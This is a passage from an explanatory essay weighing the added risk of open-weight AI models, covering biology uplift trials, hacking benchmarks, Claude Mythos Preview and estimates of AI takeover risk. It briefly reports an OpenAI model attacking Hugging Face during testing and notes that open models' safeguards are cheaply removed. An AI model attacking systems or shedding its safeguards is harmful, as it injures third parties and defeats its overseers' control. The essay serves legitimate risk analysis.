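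Amodei's proposal sets an absolute standard, since a model would have to be safe enough regardless of what other models are available. The same rule would apply to everyone, but it would be harder to meet for open models. A company with a closed model could rely partly on monitoring its users and banning some of them, while the publisher of an open model would have to show that it is acceptably safe even after strangers have removed its safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* therefore found Anthropic's position ambiguous. The company supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

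Mowshowitz thought Amodei's reply was reasonable and the letter had almost no content. He argued that the companies gave up nothing by signing and served their own interests, because a firm that sells chips or cloud computing profits when the models that run on them are cheap. He also argued that the security advantages of open-source code mostly do not carry over to weights. Of these two arguments, only the one about weights bears on whether the letter is right, since a claim that profits Nvidia may still be true.

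The programmer antirez, who believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company, while staff are testing a new model or when somebody with access makes a mistake, much as in the Hugging Face incident. He may be right about that, but the danger exists whether or not anyone publishes weights, so in the 2024 paper's terms it belongs to the baseline and doesn't show how much risk an open release would add.

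## What the evidence shows about the added risk of open weights

### Uplift over the internet

Researchers have studied the added risk of AI mostly in biology, by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. In one of the first studies, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the other gave some participants nearly all the key information, although nobody learned enough to obtain the virus.

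The participants could also search the web, but no group was limited to the web, as Kapoor and colleagues objected. The study therefore shows what a model's safeguards withhold, but not what the model adds to web search. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that published sources already contained enough information to map out several routes.

Two studies in early 2024 compared people using a language model and the web with people using the web alone. The research institute RAND had teams in each group plan a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's. This means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would still appear 64 percent of the time. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 participants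 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Neither result rules out a modest effect, which small studies often miss.

Newer trials have found that models help novices a lot with biology tasks on a computer but little in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, worked under just one of these conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had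 only the internet. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of its kind. In the trial, 153 novices were randomly assigned to use the internet alone or with the best models of summer 2025. Over eight weeks they worked, without instruction, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

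People with models did reach more of the intermediate steps in every task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Yet OpenAI's o3, one of the models available that year, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the trial.

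Experts may gain more than novices do. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs who used its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic attack, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

The early finding of little uplift therefore no longer holds for work on a computer. It still holds for novices finishing laboratory work, but only when they use models that are now more than a year old.

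### Open models compared with closed ones

The risk an open release adds beyond existing closed models depends on how capable each model is and how well the closed model's safeguards work.

In 2025 those safeguards did little to hinder users. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses from the models, most of which were closed. This supports the 2024 paper's warning against treating closed models as safe by default. Anthropic has since become much stricter. Astral Codex Ten describes its Claude Fable model as seizing up at biology questions, though less abruptly than it did at first. Stricter safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of open ones, because open models can then provide answers that closed ones refuse. Studies have repeatedly found that people can remove an open model's safeguards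 at little cost.

Open models also trail closed ones in ability. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the gap at about six months and said it had stayed there for several years. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 months. The gap in benchmark scores has varied with the models compared. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four benchmarks into a score on which the best model of each period gets 100. In the first period, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

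OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss provided the most thorough comparison of an open model with both open and closed rivals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to make it more capable at biology and hacking. They did this as an attacker might who had technical skill and a budget in the millions of dollars, and who could retrain such a model but not build one.

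The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, but often by a small margin. On tests by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, though they called their results noisy.

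The team did not retrain the other open models, so the tests probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But for biology, the team compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse harmful requests, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards stop some of those attackers, releasing gpt-oss added more than this comparison suggests.

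Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025, and only the documentation for gpt-oss included tests of what the model could do after hostile modification. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the marginal risk standard to Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection released Beam in November 2026 after judging that it would not add to the risk already present. In the company's biology trial, 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85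 percent of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros suggest that most novices could not get far in five hours even with help. But like the 2023 MIT study, the trial had no group with only the internet, and a danger that appears in one user out of ten is hard to estimate with ten users. The comparison also tests only whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3, so if Kimi K3 is already dangerous, Beam could be just as dangerous and still pass.

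The clearest added harm still comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But they consider it an open question how much open models in general add to the risk from closed ones. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson co-wrote both this review and the 2024 paper. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who are known for warning of catastrophic risks from AI, also co-wrote the review, so people on both sides of the debate share this uncertainty.

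### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the best current test of whether dangerous abilities spread from closed models to open ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic said it would give priority to companies and open-source projects that would use the model to secure their own systems. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, and Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Platformer also points out that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements that every leading company is pursuing, so others could be expected to reach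 it.

Some critics thought open models had already nearly matched Claude Mythos. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, cites a test in which the security researcher Stanislav Fort gave eight open models a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply to that test, points out that this was a textbook kind of flaw. On a harder flaw, in OpenBSD, the models mostly failed even when the researchers told them which part of the code to examine. Finding a flaw is also only half of what Anthropic had described. The other half is writing an attack that uses the flaw, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats separately.

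A real intrusion takes many such steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI found some limits to the model's abilities, but the models it tested kept getting further the longer they ran. An attacker with an open model would have to pay for that computing time.

Mowshowitz thinks open models will probably match Mythos by July 2027. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, is less alarmed. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argues that the gap between open and closed models is not fixed, and that an attacker needs more than the weights. He expects the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability. Open models have taken 6 to 18 months to gain the abilities of closed ones, and Lambert calls that delay "a total blessing"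 because it gives people time to watch what the most advanced models can do.

A delay of 6 to 18 months from April 2026 would bring an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and October 2027. Mowshowitz's deadline falls within that window, so he and Lambert disagree more about whether the delay gives defenders enough time than about the date.

As of December 2026, the evidence does not show that an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview. Reflection AI tested Beam and other open models on 50 hacking challenges, giving each model up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The two best models solved 31. Each model solved between one and six of the 14 challenges rated hard, and only one solved the single challenge rated expert. Reflection says that software designed for hacking might have raised the scores considerably. The tests also compare open models only with each other, so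 they do not show how far the best one is from Mythos Preview.

The marginal risk of an open model with these abilities would depend heavily on its release date. A release in April 2026 would have given any criminal abilities that only Anthropic and its partners had. Once several companies sell similar abilities to the public, releasing the same weights would add less risk, but it would still add some if those companies block criminal use.

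### Accidents at closed labs and the value of open research

A model can do harm even if its weights are private, as when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Open weights may also reduce some risks, because outside researchers can examine and modify the models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. People disagree about how much researchers use the largest models. One person who looked for safety research using the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 found little, and reported that people mostly work with much smaller open models. If that is still true, companies could provide much of the research benefit by releasing small models, which are also less dangerous.

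### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, has tried to quantify these costs and benefits. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt then estimated what would happen if models that could give such help had open weights, compared with a world in which no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards. His estimate is a marginal risk in the 2024 paper's sense, but for open models as a group rather than a single release.

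He estimates the cost at about 100,000 deaths a year. This is an average over many possible outcomes, and most of it comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

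The increase would have to be about 0.33 points to reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size. A smaller increase would be enough if the pandemics were deadlier. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent people would attempt an attack.

Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic about bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero, though this is compatible with Greenblatt's average because a single pandemic could outweigh hundreds of failed attacks. Astral Codex Ten also predicts that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would shock governments into a ban before a large one could happen. But it acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small attack might never happen.

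Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the economic damage of pandemics. This puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. If these were the only considerations, he would consider the releases harmful.

What changes his verdict is the effect on larger risks. He thinks open weights help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that both reduce the chance of a takeover. He puts expected deaths from takeover and other large risks at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. He does not calculate how much open weights would have to reduce that figure, but his numbers allow it. With a world population of 8 billion, 20 percent is 1.6 billion people, and

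100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 1/16,000

So a year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced those larger risks by one part in 16,000, an effect too small for anyone to measure. By the same calculation, if open weights made a takeover more likely by one part in 16,000, for instance by helping more people build powerful AI, they would cause another 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could speed up AI development in this way, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Mowshowitz, who fears losing control of AIs that anyone can run, would guess that the harms are larger.

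Greenblatt does not recommend such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he advises people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against them while models are at this level of ability. He adds that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which is close to what Mowshowitz suggests. He also thinks open weights will probably start to do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help.
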